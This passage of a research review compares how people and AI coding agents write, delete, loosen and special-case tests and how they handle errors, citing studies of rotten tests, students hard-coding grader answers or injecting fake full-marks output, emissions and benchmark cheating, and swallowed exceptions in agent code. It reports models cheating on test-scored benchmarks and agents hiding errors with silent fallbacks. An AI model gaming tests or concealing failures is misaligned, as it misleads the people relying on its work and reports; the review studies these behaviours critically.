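For the deadline explanation, the more serious limit is that students could take shortcuts only when the deadline was unrealistic. The experimenters built that link into the game, so the results can't show that it exists in ordinary work. The students also had no failing tests to disable.

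#### Reviews and surveys

Evidence from working programmers is broader but less specific. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Several of the papers concern testing:

- People whom Cao and colleagues interviewed said that schedule pressure reduced unit testing, the testing of small pieces of code.
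- Rahmandad and Weiss, also working from interviews, describe developers under pressure who work harder but begin to leave out unit tests, code reviews and documentation.
- Shah, Harrold and Sinha, who studied test teams working under deadlines, reported that developers and testers communicated less, and that unplanned leave added to the pressure.

This is fair evidence that teams test less when they are behind schedule, but it comes mostly from interviews and concerns tests that nobody wrote or ran. Someone who stops writing tests near a deadline would probably also disable a failing one, but that is an inference.

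Lack of time is not the only reason developers neglect tests. Straubinger and Fraser (2023), in *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, asked 284 professional developers 21 questions. Many felt they had too little time for testing, yet most did not want to spend more time on it, often because they found it dull or thought other work mattered more. Looser deadlines might therefore not lead developers to re-enable many disabled tests, though none of the questions was about disabling tests.

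Researchers have measured a drop in quality under pressure and collected reports of less testing, but none of these studies measured whether deadlines make programmers disable tests. The explanation is plausible, and a reviewer can treat it as one possible motive among several, but a verdict shouldn't present it as the known human reason. The best-documented finding is that people fix a bug and forget to re-enable the test they had disabled.

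Checking this directly would take fairly little work. The dates of the 949 disabling commits and of the projects' releases should both be on record, so a researcher could see whether the disabling commits cluster in the weeks before a release. The researcher would have to compare them with the other commits from those weeks, since all kinds of work may speed up then. A cluster would still be ambiguous, because teams may also run more tests before a release and so find more failures to hide. Open-source projects may also not be the best place to look, if their deadlines are less strict than those of a company with a paying customer.

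## Recognising loosened tests and code written to the test

A test report lists skipped tests as skipped, but it lists a test that runs and checks nothing as passed, so a team can rely on that test for years without noticing. This makes such tests harder to count than disabled ones. Code written to fit particular tests is even harder to count, because the tests themselves look normal.

### Tests that pass without checking anything

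Researchers use the term *rotten green* for a test that passes although at least one of its assertions never ran. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, describe a tool that finds these tests in Java projects and sorts them into four kinds. Here is one of each for the bank's fee:

```java
// Context-dependent
@Test
public void minimumFee() {
    if (settings.has("minimumFee")) {
        assertEquals(1, fee(10));
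    }
}

// Skip
@Test
public void minimumFeeWithLedger() {
    if (!ledger.isOnline()) return;
    assertEquals(1, fee(10));
}

// Fully rotten
@Test
public void smallPayments() {
    for (int amount : readAmounts("small.csv")) {
        assertTrue(fee(amount) >= 1);
    }
}

// Missed fail
@Test
public void rejectsNegativeAmount() {
    try {
        fee(-10);
        assertTrue(false);
    } catch (IllegalArgumentException expected) { }
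}
```

In the context-dependent test, the assertion is inside a branch. If the test settings contain no minimum fee, the branch never runs and the test passes. The skip test stops early when the ledger is offline, as it would with a skip marker, but the report shows a pass. "Fully rotten" covers the remaining cases, such as a loop over an empty list. Martinez and colleagues found one in Sentinel, a traffic-control library from Alibaba, where the list was always empty, so the assertion in the loop never ran.

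A missed fail is an assertion that can only fail, written where the programmer should have called JUnit's `fail()`. The bank's version is clumsy but works, because the next line fails the test if `fee` accepts a negative amount. RTj flags every assertion of this form without checking whether it ran, so a judge can reasonably leave missed fails out of a count of tests that check nothing.

For the other kinds, RTj reads the source code to list the assertions in each test, including those in helper methods. It then runs the tests and records which lines executed. A test is rotten if any of its assertions never executed. RTj has to run the tests because the source alone doesn't show that a list will be empty.

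Martinez and colleagues ran RTj on 67 Java projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub.

| Kind | Tests | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 253 | 18 |
| Fully rotten | 110 | 16 |
| Skip | 48 | 6 |
| Missed fail | 16 | 6 |
| All kinds | 427 | 26 |

The 26 affected projects are 39% of the sample, but like the share of projects with an empty handler, this figure counts every project with at least one case, and large projects will nearly always have one. Martinez and colleagues don't give the total number of tests, so a rate per test can't be calculated. The tests are also concentrated in a few projects. OptaPlanner, a planning and scheduling tool, has 111 of them, and ten projects have 369 (86%).

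Some context-dependent tests are sound. A test in StreamEx, a Java library, checks one result on Java 9 and another on other versions, so every run skips one of its assertions. RTj labels such cases separately, though it isn't clear whether they are included in the 253.

Martinez and colleagues think the developers were very likely unaware that the assertions never ran. The 427 tests therefore show that people write tests that check less than they appear to, but not that they do it to get a passing result. A reviewer usually can't tell the motive from the code, but can break the program on purpose to see whether the test catches it. If the reviewer makes `fee` return 0.2 for a payment of 10 and the test still passes, the test doesn't check the minimum fee.

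### Why people delete tests

Deleting a failing test clears the failure at once, so we may suspect that people delete the tests they find too hard to fix. Pinto, Sinha and Orso looked for evidence of this in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (2012) by comparing successive versions of six Java programs, 88 versions in all. They found 17,427 changes to tests, of which 2,541 were deletions. They then ran each deleted test on the new version of the program to see what would have happened if the developers had kept it.

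| Result on the new version | Deleted tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile, because code that the test used was gone | 1,482 | 58% |
| Passed | 947 | 37% |
| Failed | 112 | 4% |

The 112 failing tests are the suspicious deletions. Pinto and colleagues read a random 30 and judged every one obsolete. In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, one deleted test checked that no year came before 1900. The next version allowed earlier years, so the developers were right to remove the test. The sample is reassuring, but it is still consistent with up to about a tenth of the 112 deletions being bad.

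Many of the 947 passing tests hadn't been deleted. Developers had renamed them or moved them to another file, which can look like a deletion when two versions are compared. To avoid this error, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha, in *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (2025), filtered out renamed and moved tests with a tool and then reviewed the remaining 27,641 candidates by hand. They followed the same six programs commit by commit, and added a large suite of tests that Google maintains for Android devices. With this correction, they found 260 deleted tests in Gson, a Java library for the JSON data format, whereas Pinto and colleagues had counted 400 over a shorter period.

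Of the 7,326 tests deleted from the six programs, 91.4% had tested code that the developers also removed. Another 7% still passed, and 1.6% failed. All 114 failing tests came from the date library Joda-Time, whose developers wrote them as placeholders meant to fail. So neither study found a developer who deleted a valid test because it was failing.

That evidence has a gap, however, because Bhatta and colleagues ran each test on the version just before its deletion. If a programmer's change breaks the bank's minimum fee, and the same commit deletes the test that would have revealed it, the test still passes on the earlier version, so the study would class it as redundant. Any such deletions would be counted among the 518 passing tests, or among the obsolete ones if the commit also removed a method that the test called.

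But deleting 103 of the 518 reduced coverage, the share of code that the tests ran, and the developers added no new tests in the same commits to make up for it. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have been paying attention to coverage. All but two of the 103 were in PMD, a tool that checks source code, so this may be one team's habit.

Developers deleted tests in 0.47% of commits, but the Android suite supplied 89% of all commits. In the other six projects, they deleted tests in 737 of 47,860 commits, or 1.5%. About 83% of the deleted tests were removed with the whole class that contained them, usually because developers had removed a feature. A reviewer should therefore look harder at a change that deletes a single test and leaves the code it tested in place.

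### Rewritten assertions

People edit tests more often than they delete them. Pinto and colleagues found 5,111 edited tests, of which 1,121 were repairs, meaning the old test failed on the new version and the edited one passed. Developers removed at least one assertion in 271 of the repairs (24%), added at least one in 233 (21%), and changed an expected value in 61 (5%).

The 24% may include repairs in which a developer deleted one assertion and wrote a better one, so it doesn't measure how often developers loosened tests. The repairs most like the bank's loosened test are those that changed only the assertions. There were 111 of these, about 10% of the repairs, and many must have been correct responses to an intended change. Pinto and colleagues also saw developers make passing tests less strict by deleting assertions, but they didn't count these cases.

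An older research tool shows how narrow the line is between repairing a test and gaming it. Pinto and colleagues describe ReAssert, a program by Daniel and colleagues that repairs failing Java tests. One of its strategies replaces the expected value with whatever the program returned, and another reverses the comparison. Applied to the bank's missing minimum, the first strategy would give this:

```python
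def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) == 0.2
```

The test now passes, and it will fail if somebody later fixes the bug. But the same edit would be correct if the bank had just abolished its minimum fee.

### Raising the coverage score

Some teams require tests to run a minimum share of the code. A programmer can meet the requirement without checking any results:

```python
def test_fee():
    fee(10)
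    fee(1000)
```

These two calls run every line of `fee`, so its coverage is 100%, but the test fails only if the function crashes. RTj classifies this as a smoke test, not a rotten one, because it has no assertion that could be skipped.

It's unclear how often people write tests like this just to raise a coverage score. Pinto and colleagues found 1,664 added tests that would also have passed on the previous version of the program, so the developers hadn't written them for a new feature or a bug fix. Of these, 734 raised coverage. In over 90% of cases the tests ran code that the developers had just changed, which is a good reason to add a test, so they may not have been padding. The researchers didn't examine whether the tests made useful assertions.

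A team can also raise its coverage percentage by measuring less code. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) describes a commit in ConnectBot, an Android app for connecting to remote computers, that raised coverage from 4% to 29%. It reports that the developer had excluded some directories, which may have held code irrelevant to the project. If that alone explained the rise, those directories would have contained about 86% of the previously measured code (1 − 4/29). The commit message mentions creating a "combined coverage target", so the change may also have merged separate coverage reports and counted tests that the old figure missed. Either way, the 25-point rise is weak evidence of how well the app was tested.

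### Builds left failing

Developers can also leave a failure alone. Practitioners use the term *continuous integration theater* for teams that run the tools of continuous integration without following the practice. Felidré and colleagues studied this in 1,270 open-source projects, nearly all in Java or Ruby, using build records from 2012 to 2016. In 85% of the projects, at least one broken build took more than four days to fix.

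The figure is largely a result of the method. No agreed limit existed, so Felidré and colleagues took the four days from their own data, where a quarter of broken builds lasted longer. A project with many breaks is therefore almost certain to have at least one over the limit. They acknowledge that taking a threshold from the sample can make a result self-evident. The averages are more informative. Very small projects took about 20 days to fix a broken build, while large ones took one or two.

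In *Continuous Integration Theater in GitHub Actions*, Rorseth repeated the analysis on 1,156 projects that used a newer service. Half of the broken periods ended within about an hour and a half, but the average was nearly three and a half days because a few builds stayed broken for months. Rorseth concluded that very long breaks were uncommon. By the same quartile rule, 52% of the projects had at least one long break, but Rorseth kept only the latest 100 runs of each workflow, which gave each project fewer chances to have one.

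Leaving a build broken is careless, but it isn't test gaming, because everyone can still see the failure. A person who can't get a test to pass can often leave it failing instead of faking a pass. The incentive to fake one is stronger where failure is penalised immediately, as in an exam.

### Students who hard-code the answers

The clearest evidence that people special-case tests comes from Kratzke (2019), in *Smart Like a Fox*, a study of two first-semester Java courses at a German university with 192 students. A program graded the homework by running tests on it, and the students could see the results. One exercise asked for a method that counts how often a letter appears in a piece of text. Some students submitted code much like this:

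```java
int count(char letter, String text) {
    if (letter == 'a' && text.equals("Abc")) return 1;
    if (letter == '!' && text.equals("!!!")) return 3;
    // ... one line for each remaining test
    return 42;
}
```

The method returns the expected results for the test inputs written into it and 42 for everything else. Kratzke calls this *overfitting* and found three other tricks. In *evasion*, students passed the tests without doing what the assignment required, for instance by writing an ordinary loop inside a method that only looked recursive. In *redirection*, a student misspelt a method's name, learned from the compiler's error message that the grader contained a model solution, and then called that solution. In *injection*, the submission printed a line awarding full marks and stopped the program before the real grading.

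The students made 3,344 submissions, and Kratzke examined 570 of them.

| Trick | Cases | Share of the 570 |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (special-casing) | 66 | 12% |
| Evasion | 31 | 5% |
| Redirection | 6 | 1% |
| Injection | 2 | 0.4% |

These shares are too high to apply to all the students' work, because Kratzke deliberately sampled suspicious submissions, such as ones with unusually many conditions or a sudden jump to full marks. He warns against drawing conclusions about frequency. Still, at least 2% of all submissions contained a special case, even if none of the other 2,774 did. Kratzke also says that roughly 15% of students used some trick.

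Kratzke describes overfitting as a last resort for beginners who couldn't solve the problem. The stakes were modest, since students who solved more than half of the exercises could sit a test for a 10% bonus in the written exam.

Kratzke found that limiting the number of `return` statements doesn't prevent hard-coding, because students can pack the same list of answers into one long condition. Hiding the inputs would work better, but students wouldn't know why they had lost marks. He recommends giving a substantial share of the marks for randomly generated tests, since nobody can write down the answers in advance. EvilGenie, the benchmark of test gaming by models, uses held-out cases for much the same reason.

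### An engine that recognised the emissions test

The best-known industrial case is Volkswagen's diesel software. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analysed the code from the cars' engine computers. Regulators measure emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a standard schedule of speeds. The schedule determines how far the car should have travelled at each moment, so Volkswagen's software compared the car's distance and running time with stored profiles of the official tests.

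While the figures matched, the software kept the emission controls fully on. A mismatch meant the test was over, so the software cut the controls back. According to SpaceWar's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests*, the cars then emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allow.

Volkswagen had a motive to detect the test because a diesel engine must sometimes give up performance or efficiency to keep its emissions down, according to a news release from UC San Diego. Detecting the test let the company show regulators low emissions without reducing performance for drivers. Carmakers switched the code on by entering particular parameters, according to the release, so it was a product feature and not one programmer's shortcut.

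The same researchers found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. Its software limited the emission controls to the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of many official tests. The software didn't have to detect a test, because the controls would already be running during one done early in the drive.

Volkswagen's software differed slightly from the student's code in that the car really did clean its exhaust during the test, while the student's code never counts letters. The equivalent in the bank example would be a `fee` function that applied the minimum correctly whenever a test was running and dropped it for customers.

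### A compiler that recognised a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks, which are programs that computer makers run to show how fast their processors are. The results also depend on the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor and tries to make them fast. In 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of the code and data of one benchmark, an XML document converter, to speed it up with a transformation that few other programs could use.

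A compiler can recognise a test from its source code, since it reads the source of every program it translates. It can look for a pattern that occurs in the benchmark and apply the special transformation only where it finds that pattern. SPEC's notice doesn't describe the pattern, so we can't tell from it how narrowly Intel's compiler matched the benchmark.

This case is less clear-cut than Volkswagen's. Compiler makers legitimately study benchmarks to find improvements, and a faster benchmark can still produce correct output. SPEC objected that the improvement had too narrow a use, which made the score a poor guide to the speed of a customer's own programs. SPEC said it would stop publishing results that relied on the transformation, and left the old ones in its database with a warning.

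### Who is judged by the test

In all three settings, people are judged by the test rather than by how well the product works in use. A student gets marks for a letter-counting program that nobody will ever use. A carmaker needs the regulator's approval, and drivers can't see nitrogen oxides. A computer maker advertises its benchmark score, and few buyers will check it against their own work.

A second similarity, which may matter more for ordinary programming, is that the students, Volkswagen and Intel couldn't change the tests. A developer in an ordinary project usually can, and editing an assertion or adding a skip marker takes less effort than building a list of special answers, so people who control their own tests have little reason to special-case them. People who can't change the tests do have a reason, and so does a coding agent scored on tests it cannot edit.

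Developers also have to deal with the problems their code causes. If the bank's programmer writes `if amount == 10: return 1`, the same team will probably get the complaint about a payment of 20. A colleague reviewing the change would notice the line too, although they might miss a special case in a large change.

These are reasons to expect special-casing to be rare in ordinary development, but none of the studies of human code described so far counted it, and there doesn't seem to be a published human rate for ordinary projects. Tools that find bad tests, such as RTj, examine the test code, while a special case is in the program. A special case is also hard to tell from a legitimate condition. For example, a bank may charge nothing on a payment of zero, in which case `if amount == 0: return 0` is correct.

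Code written to the test can be a legitimate temporary step. In test-driven development, programmers write the test before the code, and some teachers of the method advise starting with a function that just returns the expected value. The programmer then adds a second test with a different input, which forces a general solution. The hard-coded value should disappear within minutes, so it would rarely reach a commit, though it might if the programmer is interrupted.

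So the absence of evidence probably reflects both rarity and lack of study, in unknown proportions. Kratzke's 66 cases show that people special-case tests when they are graded, but not how often professional developers do it. The most promising place to look is code written to pass tests the programmer doesn't control, such as a contractor's code for a client's acceptance tests. Searching for code with unusually many conditions, as Kratzke did with submissions, would be a reasonable way to start.

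## Comparing model and human error handling

A verdict on how models handle errors depends on matched comparisons with people, and researchers have made very few of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that an agent leaves 15% of its new handlers empty in the bank's code, and that a published study gives a human rate of 10%. The gap could be real, but it could also come from the comparison itself:

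- The agent may have had different work. If the bank gave it all the network faults, it was writing handlers where errors are most tempting to ignore.
- The project may have its own conventions. Eclipse's developers left nearly a third of the handlers in their Java tools empty, and an agent that copied the surrounding code there would do the same.
- The two figures may have different units, such as handlers in one and files in the other.
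- The human code may not all be human. Code that a person submitted last year may include functions from a model, which would make any gap look smaller.

A comparison of model and human error handling should use the same task, project and unit, with human code written without a model. In practice these conditions conflict, because human code from before 2022 is very unlikely to contain a model's work, but a fair test of an agent in today's projects needs human code from the same months, which may contain some.

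*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared pull requests that agents and people had merged into the same popular projects in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 74 of the 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) needed a fix, compared with 95 of the 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

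The comparison matches project and period well, but the agents may have taken on different tasks than the people did, and the people may have had a model's help with the code in their pull requests. The fixes also cover every kind of fault, so the 1.62 isn't specific to error handling.

### CodeThread: two versions of the same function

The closest match on task is CodeThread, the method behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* It works like this:

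1. Take a task from a coding benchmark, with its problem report, the project as it stood before the fix, and the tests.
2. Delete the bodies of the functions concerned, leaving their names and parameters.
3. Have a language model describe what the missing functions should do, and have an agent write them again.
4. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the reported problem.
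5. Have the same agent fix the reported problem twice, starting once from the human functions and once from the agent's.

If the agent succeeds more often when it starts from the human version, something in that version made the next change easier. CodeThread reports this comparison for four models on four benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent started from agent-written functions instead of human-written ones. It covers only the tasks that all four models could enter, and the task counts and the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

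| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop, 13.1 points, is also one of the best supported, because GLM 4.7 solved 117 of the 259 tasks starting from the human code and 83 starting from its own. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench represents only two tasks. Over all 406 tasks, GPT-5 solved as many from its own code as from the human code. Each agent made only one attempt from each version, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance.

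### What the odds ratio of 1.83 covers

To find out why the human version helped, the CodeThread team looked at 405 cases in which an agent had solved the problem from only one of the two versions, which was the human one in 262 cases. A language model compared the agent's functions with the human ones and sorted each difference into one of ten categories, three of which concern input checks and error handling.

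When the agent's version fell into one of those three categories, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as in the other cases (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). The overall odds, 262 to 143, happen to be 1.83 as well. When a different model did the sorting, the odds ratio was 1.70. Complexity measures, which programmers often use to judge whether code is easy to maintain, were not significant predictors.

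It would be easy to read this as evidence that models swallow errors, but the three categories contain changes with opposite effects. Here they are on the bank's `read_limit`, whose human version catches only a missing file:

```python
# Input gating: the agent adds a check
def read_limit(path):
    if not path.endswith(".txt"):
        raise ValueError("limit files end in .txt")
    ...

# Silent fallback: the agent hides a damaged file
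    except (FileNotFoundError, ValueError):
        return 500

# Error handling: the agent changes the type of exception
    except ValueError as e:
        raise LimitError(path) from e
```

The first version raises more errors than the human version, the second hides errors, and the third reports the same error under a different name. All three would count equally towards the 1.83. Input gating also includes checks that the agent removed.

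The appendix gives five examples in which the difference led to a failed test later:

| Language | Human version | Agent's version | Hides an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Reports failure when it can't move a slot | For some errors, prints a message and carries on | Yes |
| Python | Rejects a call with two lists | Accepts the call and builds a result | Yes |
| Python | Has no such check | Adds an input check | No |
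| Go | Stores the latest heartbeat when there is no error | Returns without storing it | No |
| TypeScript | Clicking an option opens a dialog | Disables the option | No |

Only two of the five examples hide an error. The examples are illustrations rather than a sample, so they don't show how common hidden errors are, and the appendix has no separate totals for the three categories. Even separate totals would understate silent fallbacks, because each difference got only one main category, and the instructions gave priority to the check when an agent had both added a check and substituted a default value.

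The team also checked how often a difference caused the later failure. They took 262 failures in which the agent's functions behaved differently from the human ones and had a model trace each failed test. The model linked 54 failures (20.6%) to the difference and classified 195 as unrelated. The 54 seem to include differences of every kind, such as a changed return value, so the share due to input checks and error handling is probably smaller.

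CodeThread's results also need caution because it has no second human author to compare with. Two people writing the same function from the same description would choose different exceptions and checks too, and the later tests would still favour the original because the project's developers wrote those tests around it. Some of the differences may also come from the description the agent received. In the published example, a function from the astronomy library Astropy, the description calls for an exception when two inputs don't fit together, but none of its four implementation steps includes that check. If the original function lacks the check too, an agent that followed the description would have been marked as adding it.

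### Newer models on checked code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made a similar comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 140 Python projects. They asked an agent to change a project whose previous changes came either from its developers or from the agent itself. The agent's own earlier changes had to pass hidden tests first, and it could retry until they did.

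Across eleven models, success on the next request was on average one point lower when starting from the agent's code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The gap was clearly different from zero for only three models. It is smaller than CodeThread's, possibly because the models are better, the agents could retry, or many of the projects are small.

Agents did much worse when nobody had checked their previous work. After one undetected mistake, they failed the next request 18 percentage points more often on average, partly because those requests were harder.

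Cuadron and Gupta don't report error handling separately. Tests seldom run error handlers, so an agent's function could also swallow the error from a damaged limit file, pass every hidden test, and count as sound code for the next request.

### The complaint that models fear exceptions

Many programmers would say experience has settled the question. In a post of 9 October 2025, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that language models "are mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He joked about a petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". He suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, though he said he didn't know what the laboratories were doing.

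He followed it with a picture of an absurdly cautious division function. The picture is funny, but it is weak evidence because the post doesn't include the prompt or show that a model wrote the function unaided.

The complaint covers two habits. The first is checking for things that can't happen, which makes code long and slow to read but hides nothing if the check raises an error. The second is returning an invented value so that the program never stops. One programmer who replied to Karpathy said that models inject fake values to make sure a function can't fail. Only the second habit swallows errors, so a reviewer who counts every extra check as a swallowed error will overstate the problem.

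Examples of the first habit are easy to find. In one case from *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build whole Android apps, GPT-5 added checks for missing values that the task didn't require. It also added a fallback that opens the app's own settings page on phones that lack a particular settings screen. Users can see that fallback, and many reviewers would be glad to have it.

Some evidence points the other way. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) gave 150 construction-safety prompts to three small models and checked whether the resulting scripts had any basic error handling, such as a try block. GPT-4o-mini included it in 3.3% of scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. These models are old now, and a short script may not need a handler, but the low rates suggest that not all language models overuse exception handlers.

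### A count of swallowed exceptions in files

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) comes closest to a matched count of swallowed exceptions. Parris built a scanner with 15 checks for code that conceals failure and ran it on 955 files from agents' merged pull requests and 955 from people's. He matched the files by language (Python, JavaScript or TypeScript) and size, and tried to exclude human files that showed signs of a model's help.

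The published counts seem to be of files that failed a check at least once. The percentages below are calculated from them.

| Check | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions swallowed or neutralised | 263 (27.5%) | 185 (19.4%) |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 (3.5%) | 35 (3.7%) |
| Null results that could mean either "nothing" or "failed" | 30 (3.1%) | 32 (3.4%) |
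| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 (8.4%) | 96 (10.1%) |

The odds ratio for swallowed exceptions is 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.0 if each file is treated as independent. The interval should be somewhat wider, because the agents' files came from only 135 projects.

An earlier pilot gave a similar result. It compared 300 files written by agents with 300 from projects that Parris describes as unchanged since before 2022. The counts were 61 agent files and 43 human files, an odds ratio of 1.5. However, the human files came from only 21 projects, and one file supplied 22 of the 32 most severe findings in human TypeScript.

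This is moderate evidence that agents' files contain swallowed exceptions more often than people's do, but it doesn't show that an agent handles a given error worse. Parris counted files, not handlers, so agents' files could contain swallowed exceptions more often because agents write more try blocks. The files also came from different projects and tasks, and the files that agents changed may contain older human code.

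Parris also has a stake in the result, because he proposed the explanation his scanner was meant to test, that training on human feedback teaches models to avoid visible crashes. His examples of "AI-typical" and "human-typical" code are illustrations, not data. He suggests a direct test, comparing a model before and after that training, but he hasn't done it.

His headline figure is higher, at 1.80 times as many severe findings per file. It counts findings rather than files, covers several kinds of fault, and relies on his own severity ratings. In Python, agents and people had similar rates in the pilot (0.11 and 0.12 severe findings per file), but agents had 2.27 times as many in the larger comparison. The Python ratio varies too much between samples to be a good basis for a conclusion about that language.

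Agents and people had nearly equal results on the two checks closest to a silent fallback, but this doesn't establish that they share the habit. For scattered fallbacks, the odds ratio is 0.94, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5, so agents' odds of having the problem could still be 1.5 times those of people. The check also doesn't match the definition used here, because it covers fallbacks spread through a program, whereas the bank's `return 500` is a single line in one handler.

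### Counts without a human side

Larger studies have counted error-handling faults in model-written code but not in human code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,579 commits by AI coding assistants and found 484,366 new faults, of which 41,374 (8.5%) were broad exception handlers. There were about 14 broad handlers per 100 commits, but all the faults came from 9.1% of the commits. A broad handler may still log the error properly.

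*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) seems to contradict this. In Java code from five models, exception-handling smells made up between 0.02% and 0.08% of all code smells, at least a hundred times less than 8.5%. Both figures are shares of all the faults a particular tool reported, so exception handling will look rare if the tool also reports every badly named variable. The languages differ too, and neither figure accounts for how many handlers the models wrote.

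We also can't infer how models compare with humans on error handling from how much more bad code they write overall, because the gap varies widely by type of problem. Paul and colleagues found that models wrote about eleven times as many inconsistent names per program as their human references, but only 6% more resource-handling faults, and less dead code.

Error-handling faults are widely claimed to be nearly twice as common in AI pull requests as in human ones. The claim is hard to assess without knowing who counted the faults, whether that organisation sells code review, how it chose the human pull requests, and what it counted as a fault. Missing checks and swallowed errors are both error-handling faults, but a reviewer would ask for opposite corrections to them.

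### Untested handlers and logging

A swallowed error lasts longer if no test triggers it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured which agent-added lines ran during testing in 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 in Python.

| Lines that agents added | Python, not tested | Java, not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Try and catch | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |
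| All listed types of statement | 67% of 21,994 | 28% of 1,927 |

The last row is calculated from the separate types. In Python, the error-handling lines are worse than the rest, but the rest are bad too. In Java the gap is much larger, though 43 lines are too few for a precise figure.

People also leave this kind of code untested. In the mature Java libraries that Lima and colleagues studied, tests missed a median of 57% of the instructions in throw statements. The agents' figure for Java was 67.5%, with a confidence interval of about 57% to 78%, so it could be consistent with the human figure. But the agents' figure covers new lines in pull requests, while the human figure covers libraries whose developers had years to add tests.

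The category "try and catch" may also be narrower than its name suggests. The researchers classified each line by the innermost syntax element around it, so a log call inside a handler probably counted as a method call. The 81% would then mostly describe the lines that open the blocks, not the code that handles the error.

Agents' logging habits matter because some error handlers only log the error. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with human changes in 81 projects. Agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of the projects, but when they did change it, they wrote more log statements relative to the amount of code. These results don't show whether agents put the log calls in error handlers, or whether those handlers also passed the error on.

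Agents failed to follow explicit requests for logging 67% of the time. They may follow an instruction not to swallow errors more often, but reviewers shouldn't assume that an agent has followed it.

### Verdicts these comparisons support

| Pattern | Best comparison | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Files with swallowed exceptions | Parris, 27.5% against 19.4% | Amplified, modestly |
| Scattered fallbacks and ambiguous null results | Parris, about equal | Perhaps shared, but the sample is small |
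| Changed input checks or error handling | CodeThread, odds ratio 1.83 for later trouble | No rate for either side |
| Silent fallback in a single handler | None | No matched count |
| Empty, log-only and generic handlers, counted separately | None | No matched count |
| Untested error handling | Agents and people in separate studies | Both do it; no matched count |

None of the studies described here gives the number of handlers per thousand lines for models and people on the same work, so we can't say whether the excess in the first row comes from more handlers or worse ones.

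A team can look for the answer in its own project by running a smaller version of CodeThread. It would choose functions with handlers that people wrote before the team used models, delete the bodies, and have an agent restore them. The description given to the agent should cover what callers need but not list edge cases, because a list might prompt the agent to add checks. A colleague who has never seen the originals can also restore some of the functions, to show how much two people differ. Someone who doesn't know who wrote which version can then count and sort the handlers.

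The main obstacle is sample size. If people leave 10% of their handlers empty and the agent leaves 15%, the team would need roughly 700 handlers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a few dozen, it could detect only a very large gap, and would learn more by reading each handler to see what happens to the error.

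## Comparing how models and people treat tests

In pull requests on GitHub, coding agents add tests more often than people do and delete them less often. In benchmarks that score a model on whether tests pass, models frequently cheat to pass them. Both findings can be right because a pull request contains the work that somebody chose to submit, often after corrections, whereas a benchmark captures whatever the model did. The pull-request studies also compare agents with people, while none of the benchmark results below includes a human cheating rate.

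### Adding tests and maintaining them

*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests that agents had worked on with 3,122 that people had written. All came from Java, JavaScript, Python or TypeScript projects with at least 500 stars. Those involving agents changed test files slightly more often (42.9% against 40.0%, an odds ratio of 1.13).

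The kind of work differed more. Two of the researchers read 339 agent and 294 human pull requests that touched tests, and noted what each did to the tests while also changing the program:

| Change to the tests | Agents | People | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 68.4% | 54.8% | 1.79 |
| Changes an existing test | 20.6% | 43.5% | 0.34 |
| Deletes a test | 0.9% | 4.8% | 0.18 |

The last row depends on only 3 agent and 14 human pull requests.

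The team also ran a detector for ten smells in test code. A few smells differed significantly between the groups, but the differences were all negligible in size. One of the ten is the ignored test, which would have given a direct comparison of disabled tests. But the agents' published figures for ignored tests match their figures for another smell in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error, and a judge should leave that comparison out.

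The 42.9% includes any pull request that changes a test file, even one that adds a skip marker or removes an assertion. It therefore doesn't show that agents' tests are good, or even new.

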